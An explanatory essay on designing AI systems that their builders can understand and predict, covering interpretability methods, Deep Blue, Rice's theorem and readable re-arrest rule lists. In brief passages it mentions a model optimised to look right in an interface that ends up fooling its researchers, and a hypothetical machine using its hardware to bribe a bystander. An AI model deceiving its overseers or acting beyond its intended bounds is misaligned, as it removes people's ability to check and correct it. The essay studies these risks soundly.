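# Designing AI systems that their builders can understand and predict

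## Designing for understanding, and studying what was already built

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a long training process rather than from instructions a person wrote line by line. Their builders know a great deal about that process but rather little about how the finished system arrives at an answer. Researchers usually build a system first and study it afterwards, somewhat as a biologist studies an organism. A smaller group tries to choose a system's structure or training method so that they can understand and predict it. Understanding a system here means being able to say what its parts do and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Predicting it means saying, before it runs, what it will do, what will result or where it will fail.

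Researchers disagree about whether designing AI systems that their builders can understand and predict is a separate engineering goal or ordinary interpretability research under a grander name. To follow the disagreement, readers need some idea of how people make neural networks.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a large calculation. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a text, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same thing. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. Whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights, as *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) explains. The weights change during training and then typically stay fixed while the network handles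 new inputs.

Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. For a language model that predicts one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and $p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the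 loss, and repeats this on more text a very large number of times.

The loss does not depend on how the network reaches its probabilities, so two sets of weights with the same loss count as equally good, even if one is an orderly procedure and the other a tangle. This is why the companies that train the largest models say they do not understand how those models work. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's problem-solving strategies are "inscrutable to us". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares the work to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

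Builders can have a network's training code and every one of its weights and still not understand how it works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them or rerun any step, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

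Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills can be described briefly and others can't. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Recognising everyday objects is even harder to summarise, because so much of the relevant knowledge is arbitrary. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them and that one in a famous song is red, but no general principle implies these facts. Most of what a trained network contains is likewise arbitrary detail taken from the world. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people best understand networks through the recipe that produces them (the architecture, the loss and the learning rule), which engineers can at least modify and reuse.

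In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He thought its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour to some extent, especially in the later education of a machine with a well-tested design. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers want a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and get one only with a struggle. Turing's teacher is in roughly the same position as a company that has tested its language model at length and can predict some of its behaviour, but cannot explain it.

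### Post-hoc and built-in interpretability

Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model after it has been trained. A typical tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes picked up features that played no part in the network's answers. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in one of its mid-sized commercial models, and he suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts. He wants post-hoc research to lead to something like an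 MRI scan for AI models, a routine check that would catch most serious problems.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models with built-in interpretability, uses causal necessity to define such designs. The parts that explain the model must lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. In a concept bottleneck, for example, a model that reads X-rays first scores a few named signs, such as fluid or a fracture, and then computes its diagnosis from those scores alone. If a doctor overrides the score for fluid, the diagnosis changes accordingly. A probe that detects fluid in an ordinary network does not meet the definition, because deleting the probe would leave every diagnosis unchanged.

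In a built-in design, the builders arrange beforehand for the parts that explain an output to be the parts that compute it. Being on the path of computation doesn't by itself distinguish these designs, because every weight in an opaque network is also on that path, even though no one can say what the weight means. Post-hoc methods sometimes find parts that are on the path and also have a meaning people can state. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their finished models, and when they turned it up, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

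Some designs fall in between. No list of named concepts covers everything a capable model needs, so engineers often add a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as built-in and say that they give up some of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability. A less noticeable failure is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a part labeled "sports" that has also come to encode gender. The model's computation does pass through this part, and switching it off has the effect the explanation predicts, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand what the model is doing.

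### Three meanings of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A weighted sum with few terms qualifies. If a risk score is two points for smoking plus one for being over 60, anyone can compute it for any patient. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, even when the whole is too large to hold in mind. Lipton's example is a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) in which one node represents all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning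 procedure. For linear models (weighted sums of the inputs), one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency is a stricter standard than Lillicrap and Kording's understanding of the recipe, since an engineer can read and modify training code without being able to prove anything about what it will produce.

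A model's type doesn't determine whether it has these properties. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The apparent meaning of a parameter can also depend on the model's other inputs. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. And linear models often approach the performance of deep networks only after engineers have reworked the inputs so heavily that they no longer mean much.

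Researchers still sort models by Lipton's three senses of transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it describes algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published weights would arguably fit that description, which is nearly the opposite of what Lipton meant. A claim that a system is "transparent by design" is hard to assess until its builders say which sense they mean.

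### The goal as AI safety researchers first put it

Lipton was writing about medical and credit models. In AI safety the worry is that a very capable system might pursue something other than what its builders intended, and here the design goal appeared in a broader form. Arbital's *Understandability principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, holds that the more the builders understand of what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it, that is, in getting it to pursue what they intend. One design aim that follows is an AI whose preferences are written down explicitly somewhere inside it. The entry goes on to include almost any feature of a design whose workings the builders think they understand. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's narrower effability principle, about how well one can describe the relations between small pieces of the AI's thought,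 is more controversial.)

As far as its author knew, everyone who argued against the broad principle also rejected one of two background claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The other is that a good future is fragile and won't come about unless someone aims at it carefully. Anyone who denies either claim has less reason to think that alignment takes deliberate design.

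Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had a more practical version, which Hubinger (2019) described as "deliberate design" in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. On this account, machine learning researchers mostly make progress by trying techniques on benchmarks and keeping what works. With much better tools for seeing inside models, they could find out why a model works and use that knowledge to improve the next one. They would also know more about how models fail. Olah expected researchers' habits to change as a result. By analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood might see nothing to fear in a bigger pile, but would be alarmed by a missing load analysis after watching an engineer do one.

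Hubinger's post, which he cautions is his own interpretation of Olah's views, lists the benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of importance. Auditing, which means inspecting the finished model and starting over if it has learned the wrong thing, comes first. Deliberate design comes second, even though Olah is its best-known early advocate.

### Is it a separate goal?

One argument for treating design for understanding as separate from the study of existing systems is that a designer can choose among all the systems that could do the job, while an analyst has to explain the network they are given, however tangled. If many of those systems are about equally accurate, as some researchers claim, one of them may be far easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues argue against post-hoc explanation on similar grounds: models with identical performance can have arbitrarily different internal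 mechanisms, so even a correct explanation describes only the model that training happened to produce.

A designer can also require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match the computation that produced the output. An explanation may be plausible without being faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model put the strategy into words. Its makers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its account could sound right but have little to do with the first model's choices. Madsen and colleagues at the developer Guide Labs propose five conditions that a design must meet to rule this out.

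An example with invented numbers illustrates their conditions. Suppose a language model computes its score for "goal" as the next word by adding 3.0 from the concept "sports", 0.6 from "news reporting" and 0.4 from an unnamed remainder, for a total of 4.0.

- *Nativeness*: the 3.0 for "sports" must be part of the computation that yields the score, not an estimate made on the side.
- *Agreement*: the explanation implies that removing "sports" will lower the score by 3.0. When someone runs the model that way, the observed change $\Delta\ell$ must lie within a set tolerance $\xi$ of the predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, so that $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$.
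- *Validity*: training must have prepared the model for inputs or concepts altered in this way. Otherwise the experiment only shows how it reacts to something alien.
- *Interpretation*: the label "sports" must accurately describe what that part encodes.
- *Coverage*: the named concepts must account for at least a set share of the score. Here they supply 3.6 of 4.0, or 90%.

An ordinary training run aims at none of these. However, they are a developer's own definitions, and they guarantee less than the word "interpretable" may suggest. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model. In a design like theirs, the sum over concepts is exact, but an ordinary network underneath determines how strongly "sports" applies, and the sum does not show how. Training for readability also carries a risk. In a passage that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his co-authors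 warn that a model optimised to look right in the researchers' interface may end up fooling them. The risk is greatest for conditions that depend on human judgement, such as the accuracy of labels.

Finally, a designer can reject a design. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *lower* risk. The data supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Checking the model's accuracy on past records would not have exposed the mistake, but a builder who can read the term for asthma can reject the model. Auditors can reject models too, but if they retrain with the same recipe they will probably get another network of the same kind, while a designer can change the recipe. Auditing and design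 overlap here, because a laboratory that audits a model, learns why it went wrong and changes the next one accordingly has started to do what Olah meant by deliberate design.

One objection is that the goal may be too broad to guide anyone. Arbital admits that its principle may be close to an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval without committing the speaker to anything, since hardly any engineer would claim to prefer ignorance. The principle doesn't specify how much performance to give up for how much understanding, and the lost performance can matter. Lipton, for example, worries that doctors' demand for transparent models might stand in the way of better health care.

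Defenders can answer that the broad principle was only a source of narrower ones, which a design can fail. For example, a probe fails the survey's criterion, and a tree with ten thousand nodes isn't simulatable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes this approach, proposing to turn assumptions about interpretability into properties that engineers can test and then build into a model's architecture or training. The answer is good but limited, because the tests are immature. Gao and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of built-in interpretability. Researchers mostly report stand-ins such as sparsity (how few parts are active or connected), but a sparse model can still have parts that each mean several unrelated things.

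A more damaging objection is that deliberate design needs post-hoc tools first. Olah's version depends on "significantly better transparency tools" that didn't exist in 2019. Builders who label the parts of a model must also check the labels, with the same tools that other researchers use on opaque networks. On this view, design is one application of post-hoc interpretability, and funders should pay for the tools first.

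Built-in design and post-hoc analysis depend on each other. Gao and colleagues expect post-hoc tools to stress-test built-in designs and suggest which concepts or modules to build, and they expect built-in structure to make post-hoc analysis more faithful. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now works in the overlap. Its "intentional design" means guiding training by understanding what the network is learning, without writing the network by hand. The two are still separate jobs, even when they share tools, just as architects and building inspectors both use tape measures. Some designs need no special tools because a person can read them directly, but these tend to be small models. The survey notes that models transparent by construction historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, and that most of the newer designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

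Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far, understanding has to be compact, and that a short account of a system with broad human-level abilities may not exist. If they are right, designers can't avoid the problem analysts face by choosing a different system, because every system good enough for the task will be too large to grasp. Olah accepts that an explanation may be very long. According to Hubinger, Olah imagines translating a network into code as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that would be faithful to the network and that people could read piece by piece. Such code would be decomposable but not simulatable, which engineers already accept in ordinary software. Olah also thought that deliberate design would have to beat automated methods of searching for good architectures before the field would adopt it. The most direct evidence that designing for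 understanding is a separate goal from studying existing systems would be a system whose builders can explain it better than a skilled analyst, with the same tools and time, can explain a conventional network of equal ability.

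## Deep Blue: known in every part, unpredictable in its moves

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. It lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996. It won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. Its builders designed the chips and wrote the program, so they could say what each part did and how the parts worked together. Deep Blue is a useful first case because, even with this understanding, they couldn't say which moves it would play.

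### How the machine picked a move

A chess program of this type works by looking ahead. From the current position it generates every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on. It can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so at the edge of the search it gives each position a score. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. If $E(s)$ is the score of a position $s$ from the machine's point of view, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the value $V(s)$ that comes out of the search is

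$$V(s)=\begin{cases}E(s) & \text{at the edge of the search}\\ \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if the machine is to move}\\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

The machine plays the move with the highest value after the opponent's best reply. Suppose that value is +0.1 for move A. Most replies to move B leave the machine a pawn up, but after one reply it loses a rook and the value falls to −5, so it plays A. Once it has found that reply, it can skip the other replies to B, because none of them can raise B's value. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, greatly reduces the number of positions the machine has to examine.

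The score $E(s)$ was roughly a weighted sum of features, $\sum_i w_i f_i(s)$, where a feature might be an extra pawn or an exposed king and the weight $w_i$ is what the builders thought it was worth. The 1996 machine had around 6,400 features, and the redesigned chip for 1997 had over 8,000. According to slides on the chip from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, the builders aimed to include every evaluation term from the chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computers, and leave room to attach more hardware if new weaknesses appeared. The slides describe 480 chess chips, 16 in each of 30 computers, that together examined 200 million positions a second on average.

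For the opening, the team gave the machine a book of prepared moves and an "extended book", which scored moves using a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. In the second game of the 1997 match, the first nine moves came from the prepared book.

### Why the builders couldn't foretell the moves

Horgan interviewed Deep Blue's builders three weeks after the 1996 match for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. When IBM's press officer suggested that they explain some of the machine's moves, Murray Campbell replied that this was hard because the search covered something like 20 billion moves. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu added that they could see only one line of moves, the sequence that the program printed as best play for both sides. Two decades later, in CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue, what can AI do for us*, Campbell said that Deep Blue had no useful way of describing exactly why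 it made a move, and that finding out would take a lot of work. In Lipton's terms, the machine was decomposable but far from simulatable.

Predicting a move is harder still than explaining it afterwards. The general reason goes by the name of Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and got a rejection letter telling him that nobody could. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains complicated enough that perfect play is not possible, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The argument runs by contradiction:

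1. Suppose that Joseph Hoane, a Deep Blue programmer who told Horgan that any cheap commercial program could thrash him, could name Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. He could then sit down opposite Kasparov and, at every turn, play the move he expected from Deep Blue.
3. His games would consist of Deep Blue's moves, so he would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. He doesn't play nearly that well, so there must be positions in which he can't name the move.

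The conclusion is only that the builders couldn't predict every move that mattered to the result. They knew the opening moves they had prepared, and any club player can foresee an obvious recapture. But they couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves often enough to play as well as it did.

A person could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, as one reader of Arbital's entry objected, and the entry's claim covers only prediction "without machine aid". But at one position per second, 20 billion positions would take more than 600 years. Running a second copy of the machine would be faster but not entirely reliable. Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because the processors searched in parallel.

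The condition about perfect play matters too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can also play perfectly. An observer may not know which of two equally good squares the player will take, but the choice won't affect the result. Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess as a whole, so one player can be better than another in ways the weaker one can't anticipate.

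"Cognitive uncontainability" is Arbital's broader term for strategies that people can't anticipate, and greater skill is only one cause of it. A program that is less competent than people may still surprise them by searching among options that they handle badly. In its strong form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it beforehand. Someone from the 11th century who saw an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner would have no reason to expect it to cool a house. Deep Blue wasn't uncontainable in this strong sense, because it played by rules that everyone knew and experts could work out afterwards what its moves achieved.

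### Surer of the result than of the moves

As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of how the game will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its title from this state of mind. The standard rating formula in chess gives an idea of how much surer they can be. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

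$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Horgan put Kasparov's rating at 2,800, and the team's manager said they had aimed for about the same level in 1996. For equal ratings, the formula gives an expected score of 0.5. Accordingly, forecasts for the 1996 match varied widely. Campbell recalled some people predicting a 6–0 win for Kasparov and others a large win for the machine. Against a club player rated 1,600, a machine rated 2,800 should score 0.999. So the builders could be confident of the outcome only when the gap in skill was large, and the two sides were closely matched in the matches that made Deep Blue famous.

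Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that forecasting a game's outcome involves more than forecasting its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will play, gives each a 5% probability. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

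An opponent should also react to a surprising move from Deep Blue in the opposite way to one from RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays a move $z$ only if its search gave $z$ a higher value than every alternative, so an opponent who thought $x$ was best should suspect that $z$ is better than it looks and that his own prospects are worse than he thought. If RandomBlue plays $z$, it has probably picked a poor move at random.

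This reasoning assumes that the machine is working properly. At the end of the first game in 1997, a bug made Deep Blue play a very bad move at random in a losing position. According to Campbell, the program could do this if it ran out of time in a certain way. The team had seen the bug a few months earlier and thought they had removed it, but they had fixed only four of the five ways it could occur.

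*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) reports that Campbell heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. In the second game, the machine made a mistake that would have let Kasparov draw, but he resigned. Campbell theorized that he had come to overestimate the machine. Kasparov's spokesman, Mig Greengard, passed on the reply that this was ridiculous, and Campbell himself later told CIO that it was "just speculation". Greengard blamed a different move, also from the second game. He said Kasparov had set a trap of the kind computers usually fell for, but the machine played something much stronger, and from then on Kasparov couldn't believe that it would leave him a draw. In both accounts, Kasparov gave the machine too much credit.

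### Actions, outcomes, limits and failures

People may want to predict at least four things about a system: its exact actions, the final outcome, the limits on its behaviour, and its failures. Deep Blue's builders had little hope of predicting its exact moves once the prepared opening ran out. They could predict that it would beat weaker opponents, but only because they knew its goal as well as its strength. If they had reversed the sign of every score, the same hardware would have searched just as deeply and steered towards lost positions.

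Arbital allows that people can sometimes manage with less. If they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. They might also infer that what a system has brought about so far is its goal, and expect more of the same. A system's past results are weaker evidence of its goal than its design, because many goals can fit the same results.

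Deep Blue's limits were much easier to predict than its moves. It wouldn't upset the board, because it only produced a move, which a member of the team then played. It considered only legal moves. It also never accepted a draw, since the rules of the program left that decision to the humans, who turned one down in the fifth game of 1996 and went on to lose. These predictions don't require knowing the best move, and a faster search doesn't make them less reliable. Arbital warns, however, that every computer is part of the real world. A tic-tac-toe machine that could somehow use its transistors as a radio and bribe a bystander would have far more options than the nine squares. Deep Blue searched only chess positions, so its builders had little reason to worry about this, but the builders of a system that makes plans about the world at large would have more.

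The builders were worst at predicting failures, considering how much they knew about the machine. They had added evaluation terms for the known weaknesses of computers. Yet a configuration error left the machine without its opening book for an entire game in 1996, and in 1997 it played the random move even though they had already looked for the bug. In the second game of 1997, one of Deep Blue's last moves put its king on the wrong square and allowed a draw that Kasparov missed. Before the deciding game, the team couldn't rule out a similar mistake. In the University of Alberta's *Murray Campbell and Kasparov's blue day*, Campbell recalls that the machine's confidence estimates kept climbing while he worried that it was "misunderstanding something". Knowing the parts did help the team after a failure, since they traced the random move to its cause and fixed the bug after the second game.

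Almost everything known about the inside of Deep Blue comes from the people who built it. Spectators could check the moves and the results but not the search, and Kasparov alleged that a grandmaster had intervened in the second game. Hoane estimated that by 1996 the team had put about 25 years of combined work into a machine that only played chess.

### Knowing where the goal sits

In the second game, the machine made a strong move that passed up a short-term advantage. Kasparov thought the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger", according to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*. The builders knew that the program contained a search and a long list of scored features, and nothing like human intuition. They couldn't have predicted the move, but they knew what kind of process had produced it.

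Arbital's *Effability principle* treats this sort of knowledge as a route to alignment: the more insight builders have into the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations, the more likely they are to align it. Its main example is expected utility, a standard theory of choice in which an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is how much the agent values an outcome $o$, and $P(o\mid a)$ is how likely it thinks that outcome is if it does $a$. So $U$ contains all the agent's preferences and $P$ all its beliefs. In chess, $U$ could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose move A has a 60% chance of winning and otherwise loses, while move B wins 40% of the time, draws 30% and loses 30%. A's expected utility is 0.60 and B's is 0.55, so the agent plays A. If a deeper search then cuts A's winning chances to 45%, the agent switches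 to B because its beliefs have changed, even though its preferences are the same.

People who haven't made this separation may conclude that an AI must be free to change its goals in order to adapt to anything, an argument that has come up many times, according to Arbital. On the effability view, understanding a designed mind means knowing where its beliefs and preferences are located and how they combine to produce a choice. The builders don't need to know every belief. The builders of a superhuman chess player couldn't, because it has beliefs about which moves win that they lack.

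Deep Blue fits this picture only partly. The rules of checkmate define a win, but the search seldom reached the end of the game, so in most positions the machine was maximising its score rather than its chances of winning. The 8,000 features are hard to classify. A penalty for an exposed king stands in for the belief that players with exposed kings tend to lose, though it looks like a preference. When the team added features between the matches, they revised such beliefs and left the goal unchanged. In the last game, Campbell was in effect worried that the score might no longer match the machine's real chances of winning.

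Arbital also makes a more ambitious argument from the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not clearly dominated by another can be viewed as maximising expected utility for some set of beliefs and preferences. It concludes that an advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function anyway, so it would be wiser to write one in on purpose and know what it contains. This advice follows only loosely from the theorems, because a system can look from outside as if it were maximising something even though no single part holds its preferences. Arbital partly concedes this by adding that such an AI might only behave that way as far as an observer could tell, and it admits that the principle is more of a hope than a finding. Still, the search for more ideas like expected utility motivated the "agent foundations" research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute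 (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Arbital warns that such ideas may have to be developed one after another, in which case the work needs to start early.

The main rival is the supervisability principle, which focuses on larger pieces. Its supporters argue that people can't compare a small part of an AI's thinking with something they already know to be aligned, but can compare whole behaviours with human behaviour. They conclude that designers should put their effort into making the AI's behaviour match the human example as faithfully as possible. Supporters of both principles want to understand the system, but they disagree about which part of it to make clearest.

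In chess, a supervisable design would be a program that learns to copy grandmasters' moves. Its trainers could check every move against a human's, but they couldn't tell from the comparison whether an unfamiliar move was a blunder or an improvement. Deep Blue's team had an easier choice because imitation hadn't worked. Hoane told Horgan that the techniques that tried to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". He was describing the methods of 1996, before programs could learn much from examples, so his remark is weak evidence against the principle today.

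### Arguments that understanding is impossible

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. People sometimes take Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can verify what an AI will do, but it does not rule out verifying a particular program.

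Suppose an algorithm could recognise every program that squares numbers. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we can write a new program that first runs $a$ on $i$ and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares numbers exactly when $a$ stops on $i$, because otherwise it never returns anything. We could therefore use the recogniser to determine whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which Turing had already proved no algorithm can solve.

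But a designer doesn't have to deal with arbitrary programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will always eventually return a legal chess move. Yet a programmer can wrap any chess engine in a few extra lines that stop it after two minutes, check its answer against the list of legal moves, and play the first move on the list if the answer is missing or illegal. If the wrapper and the hardware work, every program built this way will return a legal move, even if nobody understands the engine inside. Similarly, many programming languages have rules about data types that make one class of error impossible. Other designers limit themselves to systems with finitely many states, or use checks that raise some false alarms.

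A guarantee of this kind may not be worth much. The first legal move on the list could be terrible, and the random move Deep Blue made in 1997 when it ran out of time was also legal. Rice's theorem leaves open whether designers can find a class of programs that are capable enough to be useful and can also be checked for a property that matters.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that certain decisions of intelligent systems are unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that certain decisions are incomprehensible, meaning that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of them. He mainly means superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains, and grants that narrow systems, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are explainable.

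One of his examples is a neural network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights wouldn't tell the applicant much. An explanation that gave only the top two facts would leave out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Whether it would have been depends on the numbers. Suppose the lender approves any score above zero, two facts about debt and income contribute −10, and the other 98 can add at most +4 in total. Those two facts are then enough to guarantee a refusal. An explanation that gave them and the +4 limit would be short and completely accurate about the decision, although it wouldn't reproduce the exact score.

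Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N-1$ shorter ones, so no lossless method can shorten every string. If a decision, together with the model and data behind it, corresponds to a string that can't be shortened, nobody can simplify it without losing something. The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that the systems people build are like them. A short description also isn't necessarily an understandable one. Deep Blue's search of 20 billion positions has a fairly compact description (the program, the starting position and the time limit), apart from the quirks of its parallel processors, but that description doesn't help anyone see why the machine chose one move over another.

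He considers the designer's obvious answer, which is to build an AI that only makes decisions it can explain. He rejects it because such an AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so might itself be unsafe. This may be a good objection, but he doesn't estimate how much worse the decisions would be, and a builder could reasonably accept a slightly worse decision in exchange for a reason that people can check.

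Yampolskiy's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. He matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and since some true statements are unprovable, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a machine reaches any decision by a finite computation, and the full record of that computation is a proof that the program leads to that decision. There may be no proof that the decision was the best one, but that is a different question. Yampolskiy also cautions that the mapping may not preserve the meaning of the subject.

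He is more persuasive about length. The full record may be too long for anyone to read through, as it was for Deep Blue. He also expects superintelligent systems to use concepts that no human is clever enough to follow, but that is a forecast about systems nobody has yet observed. At most, his arguments show that some decisions of some systems won't have explanations that are both complete and readable. Deep Blue's builders were already in that position, but they still knew its goal, its limits and the procedure behind every move.

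### If the evaluation is learned

Builders no longer have to write the evaluation by hand. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell attributes most of the progress in AI since 1997 to machine learning. The article's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Suppose a chess engine kept Deep Blue's search but got its scores $E(s)$ from a neural network trained on the results of past games. Its builders could still predict that it would play only legal moves, try to win, and beat weak players. Vinge's principle would apply to it just as it did to Deep Blue, so an engine's unpredictable moves don't show whether its builders understand it.

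The network's score is harder to understand than Deep Blue's. If Deep Blue rated a position at +0.8, its builders could list the terms, perhaps +1.0 for an extra pawn and −0.2 for a weak king. The network would compute +0.8 from many weights, none of which has to represent a pawn or a king. Deep Blue's team could also add a term to address a newly discovered weakness, whereas the network's owners would have to retrain it and then test whether the weakness was gone and whether anything else had changed.

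Deep Blue differs less from a large neural network when it comes to explaining a single move. In the CIO interview, Campbell called large neural networks "black boxes", but he also cited Deep Blue as a system that couldn't usefully explain its choices. Even when people can read the evaluation function, the move depends on a search through billions of positions. The hand-built design helped more with finding and fixing faults, though the team still missed one cause out of five.

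## Short rule lists for predicting re-arrest

People could read Deep Blue's evaluation because they had written it, but a program that learns its rules from data can also be short enough to read. The best-known example comes from American criminal justice, where courts use risk scores to help decide on bail and parole. One of these scores, COMPAS, uses more than 130 factors to rate each defendant from 1 to 10, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and claimed that they were racially biased.

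In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) used ProPublica's records to test whether a model anyone could read would predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS, learns a list of if-then rules.

### Three rules and a default

CORELS ran ten times, each time on a different nine-tenths of the data. In seven runs it arrived at these rules for predicting whether a defendant would face a new charge within two years:

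1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the prediction is yes. Once he turns 23, none of the first three rules applies and the prediction becomes no. Anyone can work this out in a few seconds, so the list, unlike Deep Blue, is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

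We can know exactly what the list will predict for the man, but the prediction may still be wrong. Averaged over the ten runs, the lists correctly predicted the outcome for 66.5% of the defendants outside the training data. COMPAS did so for 66.0%, if a medium or high score counts as a yes. The difference is well within the variation between runs. Neither method is very accurate. About 46% of the defendants did face a new charge, so always predicting no would have been right 54% of the time.

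According to Angelino and colleagues, another team, Dressel and Farid, later matched COMPAS with a different method that used only age and prior convictions.

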